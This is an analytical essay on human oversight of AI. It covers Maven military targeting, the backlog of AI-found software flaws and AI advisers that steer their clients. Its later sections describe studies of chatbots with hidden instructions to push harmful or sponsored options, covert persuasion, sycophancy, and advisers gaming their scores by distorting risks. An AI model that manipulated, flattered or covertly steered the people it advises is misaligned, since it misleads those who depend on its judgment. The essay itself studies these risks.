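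In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor said he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Maven's detection of the vehicle was correct, but it did not establish who was inside. The commander had to judge that during the raid, with no earlier information about the vehicle.

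*Maven's dawn*, which the monitoring group Airwars published on 18 November 2026, also looks at Somalia, where US forces began using Maven in December 2017. It finds that civilian harm increased when AI was introduced, and it finds no evidence that AI reduced that harm.

This is weak evidence that Maven caused the increase. The military rarely discloses which strikes the software supported. According to Airwars, the first such public disclosure about individual strikes came in February 2024, after attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Researchers can therefore compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived in Somalia, but not between strikes that used it and strikes that did not. In March 2017 the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia, which could have raised civilian harm without any AI.

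The AI also may not have contributed much at first. Manson told Hendrix that the early algorithms flickered on and off and marked everything in view, which annoyed the drone analysts so much that they soon stopped using them. Project Maven had to send someone to work alongside the analysts and persuade them to try again. The breakthrough came when an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen. The Airwars study is more useful as evidence against the claim that AI made American strikes safer for civilians, because supporters of that claim would have to explain why the improvement does not appear in Somalia.

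### Human approval and human control

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), describes the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions as a growing concern. Witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The witness list had no one representing the Pentagon or Palantir.

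Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions. Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, explains that approval of the final list covers only part of the problem, because militaries are using AI to help decide who the targets are, how much force an attack needs and how heavily to weigh likely civilian harm. An officer who approves a strike may be accepting AI-assisted judgments on all three.

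The Minab strike supports the witnesses' point, because several people approved the target. A legal duty of human authorisation, which some members of Congress have proposed, would not by itself have saved the school. The Pentagon's existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson considers this wording vague and thinks it implies supervision rather than human decision-making.

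She also argues that outsiders would need to know more than that a human always decides, including how little time the decision now takes and whether the person would doubt the machine or themselves first. The military could measure some of this by recording how many minutes reviewers spend on each target, how old their images are and how often they consult a source outside the main database. The share of recommendations they reject is harder to interpret, because a rate close to zero could mean either that the list is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Commanders could find out which by adding known schools and clinics to the target lists for exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as Utah could test its physicians with deliberately wrong prescriptions.

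### The remedy was another AI check

After the strike, Palantir built tools for Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, including errors that human reviewers may have missed. In June the Pentagon announced a similar project using AI agents. One idea is to compare each target automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

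After people failed to catch the error, the response was to give AI more of the checking, and there is a good case for that. The analyst's remark, satellite images and business listings all contained evidence about the school, but they were scattered across systems that nobody had time to search for every target. Software can search all of them for 1,000 targets without getting tired. If an automated system had linked the analyst's tool to the main database in 2019, the remark might have reached the people who maintained the target list years before anyone needed to hurry. Better automatic links between these systems would probably have protected civilians more here than requiring another human sign-off.

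An automated check could also give reviewers time to think. Suppose 1,000 targets include five that are civilian sites. A check that flags 90% of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the other 995 will produce about 54 warnings. Twenty reviewers who have one hour for the whole list could then spend about 22 minutes on each warning instead of 72 seconds on each target.

The check has to draw on information that did not come from the original database, or it will repeat the same error. But an enemy who knows that the Pentagon consults public sources such as Google Maps can create false warnings by listing a barracks as a school, so people would still have to decide which warnings to believe.

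Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, sees a risk that people will rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. Central Command's staff reportedly relied on Maven to catch stale intelligence even before it had tools for doing so. With such tools, they would have better grounds for trusting the system and even less reason to examine a target it had cleared. In the example, about four in ten target lists would still contain at least one civilian site among the roughly 946 targets without a warning.

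## Software flaws found by AI faster than people can fix them

Engineers can usually test a report of a security flaw before acting on it, unlike people reviewing military targets, who can rarely test the software's recommendation. A good report includes an example that the engineer can run to make the program fail. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, as saying that engineers can verify such a report right away. Maintainers, the engineers who look after these programs, also know their code well. Their main difficulty in 2026 was that AI found far more flaws than they had time to fix.

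Much of the public evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to secure critical software before anyone used AI to attack it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), the company gave Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and others access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but in these scans it does the job of a narrow service, reporting flaws and leaving people to decide what to do about them.

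### From a report to an installed fix

A report protects nobody until several further steps are complete, and people still take part in most of them.

| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming | Reproducing the failure and checking that nobody has already reported or fixed it | Outside security firms or the maintainers |
| Ranking | Judging how much harm the flaw could do and how soon it needs a fix | AI first, then the firms and maintainers |
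| Writing | Changing the code | Maintainers, sometimes starting from an AI's draft |
| Testing | Checking that the change stops the attack and breaks nothing else | Automatic tests and maintainers |
| Releasing | Publishing a new version | Maintainers |
| Installing | Updating every computer that runs the program | Automatic systems or each computer's owner |

The first delay is in confirming that the flaws are real. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Six outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real, but had not reviewed the other 31,600 or so. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". As Amdahl's law implies, faster scanning would now mostly lengthen the queue for review.

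In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a free service that sends them reports without any human review. The service, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), is intended for teams that already keep up with verified reports, and they have to confirm the findings themselves. In a trial of 97 serious findings from an early version, professional testers judged only one invalid, although 11 duplicated known issues or other findings.

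The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had a worse experience. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that they rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. The gap may arise partly because a testing firm checks whether a fault is real, while a maintainer also checks whether anyone could exploit it in normal use. Anthropic's 94.2% includes real faults that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers could not normally reach the code. A maintainer can run the example quickly but may need hours to work out whether the failure matters.

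### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has been tracking Anthropic's public ledger of findings. In the November version, 217 flaws were marked as fixed and another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws to its total and recorded only 15 more fixes.

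Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure, 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The figure of 217 includes only ledger entries marked "fixed". 629 is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, but it is still only 12% of those reported.

A post on Openwall's security mailing list (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures from May, allowing an estimate of how fast the backlog grew.

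| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The estimate is pessimistic, because some reports are false alarms and many had only just arrived. Still, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

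### Twice as many recorded flaws

Glasswing accounts for little of the overall increase. Publicly disclosed flaws receive identifiers called CVEs. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

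VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase in reported flaws to AI. However, the firm found only 1,061 flaws explicitly credited to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Many researchers probably use AI without mentioning it. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also lists causes other than AI, such as organisations clearing old backlogs and the growing amount of software in the world.

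Large companies have fixed flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month on average in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Google released 3,686 security fixes for its desktop Chrome browser between January and October, up from 270 in all of 2025. These companies own their code, employ engineers to repair it and have their own AI tools, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. How fast people can fix flaws therefore depends a good deal on money and organisation.

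### Late patches and broken systems

Releasing a fix can make a flaw more dangerous for anyone who does not install it, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find out what was wrong. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked websites after the developers of PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, fixed a serious flaw on 21 October. Within two days, 96% of sites showed a fixed version where a hosting company installed updates for its customers, compared with 13% where owners had to install them themselves. After two weeks, the share for the second group was 23%. The real shares are somewhat higher because some owners can install the fix without changing the version number that outsiders see. Five days after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed the flaw as used in attacks.

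Managed hosting replaces thousands of separate human decisions with one. A faulty update can therefore reach thousands of sites at once, so somebody has to test each update first, which takes time.

In November 2026, a series of outages drew attention to the danger of installing updates too quickly. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* gives the dates and stated causes of most of them. Officials explained the National Security Agency (NSA) outage separately.

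| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Attributed to security patching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix | No |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A network malfunction | No |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems | No |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | No |
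| 17 November | NSA | Patches to PHP | Yes |

The NSA's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did not come back up as expected after patching (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". Clayton's explanation does not establish that AI found the flaw or that staff skipped any tests.

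The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* relays The Washington Sun's broader claim that experts blamed most of the failures on attempts to fix flaws identified by AI. The official explanations support a link to patching only for the NSA. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage but did not say what the earlier network fix was for. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

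### Ranking the flaws that matter

Maintainers and computer owners would have much less to worry about if they knew which flaws attackers would use. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that, by VulnCheck's count, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. By the time of NDTV's report, CISA, which uses a stricter list, had confirmed attacks on 283 flaws in 2026, compared with 245 in all of 2025, a much smaller rise than the doubling of recorded flaws. Attackers had used two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic.

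Suppose attackers will use 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, and a ranking system selects 5,000 for urgent repair, including 1,260 (90%) of those 1,400. A few people could then prevent most of the harm by fixing the 5,000 first. The other 140 dangerous flaws would be among the 95,000 marked as less urgent.

The share of flaws that attackers use has held steady at 1.4%, but the number they use still doubles when the total doubles. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, warns against calculating this share, partly because more organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the number of records without any change in attacks. Evidence of an attack may also take months to appear. Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Attackers may have left most flaws alone because they too had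 limited time, and AI could remove that limit.

Someone also has to rank the flaws well, and the public institutions that used to help are struggling. In April, the US standards agency NIST stopped fully analysing older entries in its vulnerability database and moved about 29,000 of them into a category called "Not Scheduled". In June, CISA dropped its fixed repair deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers were already exploiting and those on machines exposed to the internet.

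AI already does some of the ranking. In an early round of Anthropic's research, Claude removed duplicates and reordered its findings before any human researcher saw them, according to VentureBeat. But its severity ratings are a poor guide to urgency. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who relied on Claude's ratings and handled only those two categories would skip less than a tenth of the flaws.

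Severity is also only part of what an organisation needs to know. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends considering whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected machine is exposed and how much the business depends on it. A hospital's staff may know that one old server controls the pharmacy. To rank flaws equally well, an AI would need detailed knowledge of the hospital's systems and how they fit together. Choosing what to repair first is part of integration, so giving that choice to an AI is a partial handover even if people still approve every repair.

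AI rankings of software flaws are easier to check than AI diagnoses or targeting decisions, because attacks eventually reveal many of the flaws that mattered. An organisation can compare last year's rankings with the attacks that followed and see whether its staff or the AI did better.

### Fixes written by AI

Early in 2026, Anthropic brought in outside professionals to write patches for the flaws Claude had found. By August, its Claude Security product was suggesting a fix with each finding in a customer's own code. SecurityWeek reports that a person must approve any fix before deployment. TechInformed reports that OpenAI has a similar tool, Aardvark, and that Amazon and Microsoft use internal agents to find and repair flaws.

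Claude Security's first users patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. But companies fixing their own code don't have to wait for an outside maintainer to respond to a report, so the AI's drafts may explain only part of the difference.

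Reviewing a fix is usually quicker than writing one. An engineer can repeat the original attack to see whether the fix stops it, but checking whether it breaks something else is harder, because tests cover only the situations someone thought of. If a fix took a maintainer ten hours to write and an AI's draft took two to review, the maintainer could handle five times as many fixes by reviewing drafts. But between May and November, Anthropic's reports grew more than six times as fast as the patches, so a fivefold increase would not have kept up if every report had needed a fix.

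Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises organisations to take people out of part of the process by installing patches automatically wherever they can accept the risk of an outage, because "delay is now the primary risk". This is sensible for an ordinary office computer, which someone can restart or restore. In a hospital or an intelligence network, however, an outage may do more harm than a few days' exposure to a flaw that attackers are not yet using. Anthropic is also putting $35 million in credits into open-source security, partly to automate scanning and patching, according to The Next Web (2026).

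### Securing the world's software

Securing software is close to the kind of pivotal task that a safe set of AI services would have to do. If defenders repaired most of the world's important software and kept it secure, a dangerous AI or its users would find it much harder to break into other systems. This work also fits Critch's idea of a pivotal process, because thousands of teams can each make small repairs.

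Slow human steps hurt defenders more than attackers. A defender has to repair a flaw without breaking the program and then get the fix onto every computer. An attacker needs only one computer without the fix, and may not care what else breaks. If attackers hand more of their work to AI while defenders keep people at every step, defenders will be under strong pressure to hand over more of their work too.

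The surge in reported flaws may be temporary. In *Significant raise of reports*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) suggests using AI to check new code before developers add it to a program. Maintainers would then mainly fix flaws left over from earlier years, and the backlog would eventually shrink.

Anthropic has also proposed getting more protection from each human decision by closing off code that outsiders don't need to reach, which guards against all the unknown flaws in that code. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that the maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, made such a change in version 10.6 after Anthropic sent them its findings. On computers whose owners have installed that version, people who have not logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code.

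## AI advisers that can steer the people they advise

Most advice about plans is much harder to test than a report of a software flaw. A minister deciding whether to close the schools depends on an adviser's account of the drawbacks and risks, and an adviser that gains from a particular answer can slant that account. Even an AI that can only talk, like Bostrom's oracle, affects the world through the people who follow its advice. Drexler argues in his chapter on advice that developers can remove an AI adviser's reason to manipulate anyone by changing what they reward it for.

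### Two ways to score an adviser

Suppose the health ministry is choosing between two plans. The adviser estimates that plan A is worth 100 on some scale of benefit and plan B is worth 90. If the adviser describes both fairly, the ministry is equally likely to choose either.

Developers could score the adviser on how things turn out. If p is the probability that the ministry accepts the advice to choose A, and V is the value of a plan, then

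outcome score = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × V(B)

If the ministry is 50% likely to choose A, the score is 95. If the adviser exaggerates B's risks until the ministry is 90% likely to choose A, the score rises to 99. Each extra percentage point adds 0.1, so the adviser scores higher with any wording that makes the ministry more likely to choose A, even if it is misleading. Drexler expects such an adviser, at a minimum, to distort its assessments of costs, benefits and risks.

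His alternative is to score the adviser only on what follows if the client takes the advice:

conditional score = expected value of the outcome, given that the ministry accepts A

This score is 100 whether p is 50% or 90%. Drexler argues that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how likely the action is, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating.

The adviser's exaggeration makes the better plan more likely only if the adviser has valued the plans correctly. Suppose plan A relies on compulsory testing, and the ministry's staff know that the public will resist it, so A is worth only 80. Raising p, the chance that the ministry chooses A, from 50% to 90% then lowers the true expected result from 85 to 81, while the adviser still calculates a rise from 95 to 99. The staff's knowledge could have protected the ministry from this mistake, but the adviser persuaded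 them to disregard it by exaggerating.

The conditional score also has drawbacks, because it gives the adviser no reason to propose a plan the client would accept. A plan worth 101 scores higher than plan A even if only one ministry in 100 would accept it, and a ministry offered only that plan would almost always end up with B. Drexler's adviser partly avoids this problem by offering several options with different trade-offs.

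The score also stays at 100 whether the adviser describes B fairly or falsely, so developers have to reward accurate descriptions separately. They can do this for the plan the ministry adopts by comparing the forecast with the result. But if the ministry chooses A, nobody finds out whether B was as risky as the adviser claimed.

### When acceptance carries information

Drexler's argument also assumes that clients who accept the advice are otherwise like those who reject it. Suppose the adviser serves many regional health authorities, and Plan A is worth 120 to the well-staffed half and 80 to the understaffed half. If they all accept it, the conditional score is 100. Now suppose the adviser makes the plan sound so demanding that only the well-staffed authorities accept it, and the others fall back on a plan worth 60.

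| | All authorities accept | Only well-staffed authorities accept |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional score | 100 | 120 |
| Average result for all authorities | 100 | 90 |

The adviser has raised its score by frightening away the clients with the hardest problems, much as a surgeon can improve a survival rate by turning away the sickest patients. This is still manipulation, even though it discourages clients from accepting the adviser's help.

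Developers can fix the score by basing it on what would happen if a coin toss decided which authorities adopted the plan. Adoption would then not depend on staffing, so the adviser's wording could no longer affect the score. Developers could run this experiment for small decisions, but no government would choose its epidemic strategy at random. For large decisions, they would have to estimate the result with a model, and the score's accuracy would depend on the model's accuracy.

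### Training on users' approval

Commercial chatbots learn mostly from people's preferences rather than from the results of their advice. Companies ask people which of several answers they prefer and train the model to produce more answers of that kind. Preferences are easy to collect and available immediately, whereas the results of advice may take years to appear. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which users preferred answers from models trained further on user preferences to answers from models without this further training.

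One side effect is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a 2026 study which found that sycophantic chatbots validate users' beliefs and opinions almost 50% more than other people do when judging the same situation. Users still trusted and preferred these chatbots.

A flattering adviser does harm by endorsing whatever the ministry already favours, not by pushing a plan of its own. Suppose 70% of the plans the ministry's team draws up are good. An honest adviser endorses 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, so a plan it endorses has a 91% chance of being good. A flattering adviser endorses 95% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones, so a plan it endorses has only a 73% chance of being good. A team that mistakes the flatterer for the honest adviser will be 91% sure of each endorsed plan, even though more than a quarter of those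 plans are bad.

Drexler concedes that if developers compete for users, advice that maximises appeal will often be harmful, just as news stories that maximise attention are often false. He expects that, without effective counter-pressure, competition will favour systems that strongly manipulate people's choices, and he thinks it already does. He expects the main concern to be people who use AI to deceive others for profit and power, rather than AI systems with aims of their own.

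This conflicts somewhat with another part of his report, where he wants design services to use detailed models of human approval and disapproval. Such a model could help a service drop options that people would hate once they understood them, but a seller could also use it to work out which description of an option would get a client to agree.

Drexler's derivation, with the repair above, shows that developers could build an adviser with no incentive to manipulate. A large buyer such as a health ministry might be able to demand one and inspect how the developers trained it. But someone choosing a chatbot on a phone can judge it only by how satisfying its answers are, which rewards flattery.

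### Human judgment in unfamiliar situations

Both of Drexler's scores also rely on human judgment of a plan's value, which may be wrong. Wei Dai raised this problem when Drexler's report was a draft. Drexler told Dai the problem was critically important, but by Dai's count the finished report covers it in three short paragraphs.

Dai compares "human safety problems" to two known weaknesses of machine learning. A system that works well on data like its training data may fail on other data. An attacker can also search for an input that makes it fail, such as a picture altered slightly so that a classifier misidentifies it. Human moral judgment likewise developed in a limited range of situations, and Dai sees no reason to expect it to be free of these weaknesses.

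AI advisers could steer people badly even if nobody intends harm. A well-meaning AI could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them something as hard to resist as a much improved video game. While looking for the plan a client would like best, it could find one that appeals to a flaw in the client's judgment, much as an attacker finds an image that fools a classifier. It could also make a moral argument that is persuasive but wrong, without any intent to deceive.

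Dai's example of an unfamiliar situation is a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have evolved by accident. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if someone has saved the creatures or an identical copy is running elsewhere. The player can get little guidance from instinct, and leaving the game running is not automatically the safe choice, because the computer might do more good if used for another task.

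People have some protection because instinct and deliberate reasoning can check each other. Instinct can stop someone whose grand theory calls for killing, and reasoning can correct an instinct that no longer fits the circumstances. Dai agrees, but points out that the two sometimes err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want. Cults show that human persuaders can already get past both. Shah was more hopeful, because explicit reasoning has served people well in surroundings very unlike those in which it evolved. Dai replied that reasoning may eventually reach the right answer, given time and friendly discussion, but can be wrong for a long while first. An integrator with a deadline may have to decide before then.

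Dai argues that deliberate manipulation is easier to carry out than to defend against, because a manipulator can check whether the target has started to behave as intended, and an AI can learn from that signal. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Refusing all outside contact would block the useful information too. Dai adds that people who are unsure of their values are at a disadvantage against anyone with a simple goal.

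Shah suggested that the services model could help. If AI can provide any service, it can estimate how disruptive a technology will be, point out people's blind spots, or warn that a plan would close off later choices. Dai asked how anyone would build such services. There are too few past examples of disruptive technologies to train a narrow system, which would probably miss whatever was new about the next one. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many of the risky technologies, and it could replace many of the narrow services. People would also need a way to tell whether the general reasoner's warnings were right.

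Shah admitted that he could not say how to implement such services, and was offering ideas without first asking whether they were feasible. Dai's reply is strongest against a service that has to foresee the effects of something unprecedented, and weaker against more modest help, such as checking whether a plan is reversible. A service could do that without any general theory of human values, for instance by listing which contracts the ministry could still cancel after a month.

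### Chatbots against champion debaters

Experiments can partly test Dai's claim that manipulation is hard to tell from useful information. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction protects people only if they can tell good reasons from bad ones during a conversation.

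Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers compared each shift in agreement with the shift after a chat unrelated to politics.

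| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | Lead of the AI over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any individual human persuader. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

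The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that talking to an AI also produced sizeable changes in civic behaviour.

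The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It sent an average of 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasive effect.

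Accuracy mattered much less. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This supports Dai's view that people struggle to tell manipulation from information. It also weakens the natural defence of asking for more evidence. If the adviser selects that evidence, a minister who doubts a recommendation and asks for more gives the adviser another chance to persuade.

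A ministry could limit its AI advisers to short, slow messages. In the experiment, such a limit reduced the AI to the level of a well-coached champion debater, who would still be a formidable adviser when arguing for one side. The ministry would also lose some of the speed and detail it wanted from AI.

### Advisers with a hidden stake

Participants in that research knew that their partner was arguing for something, but other experimenters tested advisers that posed as neutral. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, such as choosing a product or handling a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the problems with one of three assistants. One tried to help, one had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option, and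 one had a similar hidden instruction and a set of established psychological tactics.

In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative assistant, 60% with the one that also had the tactics, and 28% with the helpful assistant (36% in the paper's abstract). In the emotional problems, the share was about 42% with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the helpful one. The tactics added little, so a company would not need an expert in psychology to build an assistant that misleads its users. In the financial problems, 87% of people with the plain manipulative assistant still found it helpful.

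These groups were small, with about 39 people for each assistant and type of problem, and nobody stood to lose real money. In a larger experiment with a real choice, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

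| How the shop presented sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First among a chatbot's suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

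The persuading chatbots are close to the extreme case of Drexler's outcome score. A sponsor gains from every sale but not from the reader's enjoyment, so the score is the probability of acceptance. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were no better than the rest.

Two of the results matter for leaders who choose from options an AI lists. Putting an option first had little effect, but how the chatbot talked about it had a large one, so shuffling the list would do little to protect a minister who also reads the AI's comments. The labels hardly helped either. The researchers had told these readers in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, yet the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could easily be due to chance.

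However, the chatbot that hid its intent persuaded a third fewer readers than the one that did not. An adviser that has to avoid detection by attentive staff may therefore have less influence.

The stakes were also low. When Salvi and colleagues offered readers a dollar instead of the book, more than 60% took the money, so most did not care much about their choice. Learning which books were sponsored led only about another 5% of the readers in the persuasion groups to give theirs up. Someone choosing a hospital's drug supplier would presumably compare the alternatives more carefully.

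### Influence without any intent to persuade

An AI adviser can change people's beliefs even when it isn't told to persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. When the AI was told to offer only relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than when it was also told to persuade. An AI told to persuade without using evidence reduced belief much less. This influence was welcome because it moved people away from conspiracy theories, but an adviser that gave accurate but one-sided facts would influence people in the same way.

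Even a chatbot that avoids taking sides can shift opinion in one direction. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people discussed an issue with a voice chatbot and rated their opinion on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Chatbots that argued for each end moved opinion toward that end, by 0.96 and 0.38 points. A chatbot with no instruction to steer moved opinion 0.37 points toward "not far enough", about as much as the less persuasive of the two that argued a side.

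Drexler's conditional score would not prevent this, and he doesn't claim it would. The score removes the incentive to distort, but a service still has to choose which facts to mention. If every official in a ministry consults the same service, they will all share any bias in that choice, much as the Minab reviewers shared an outdated record.

### From voters to officials

Most of this research is about the public, for whom the danger may be smaller than the experiments suggest. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

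Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make people sit through a persuasive conversation.

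In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no sign of AI persuasion working in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon also thinks real influence may be harder to achieve than the experiments imply. Hackenburg and colleagues note that getting 14 minutes of a person's attention is difficult without paying for it.

That protection does not extend to the human integrator. A voter can ignore a campaign's chatbot, but a minister chooses to consult an adviser about the decision at hand and reads the answer carefully. The minister is therefore closer to the people in the open conversation than to those whose chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up.

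The effect also fades with time, which helps voters more than officials. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. A voter persuaded in spring may have returned to the old opinion by an autumn election, but an official may sign an order an hour after the conversation, and changing their mind later will not undo it.

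None of these experiments tested trained officials making decisions in their own field. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) comes closest in subject, with chatbots that argued for higher or lower defence spending, but its participants were ordinary online workers. Participants with moderate views were easier to persuade than those with strong views, who tended to resist or even moved the other way. A general with firm opinions might be equally hard to persuade, but firm opinions also make it harder to accept good advice.

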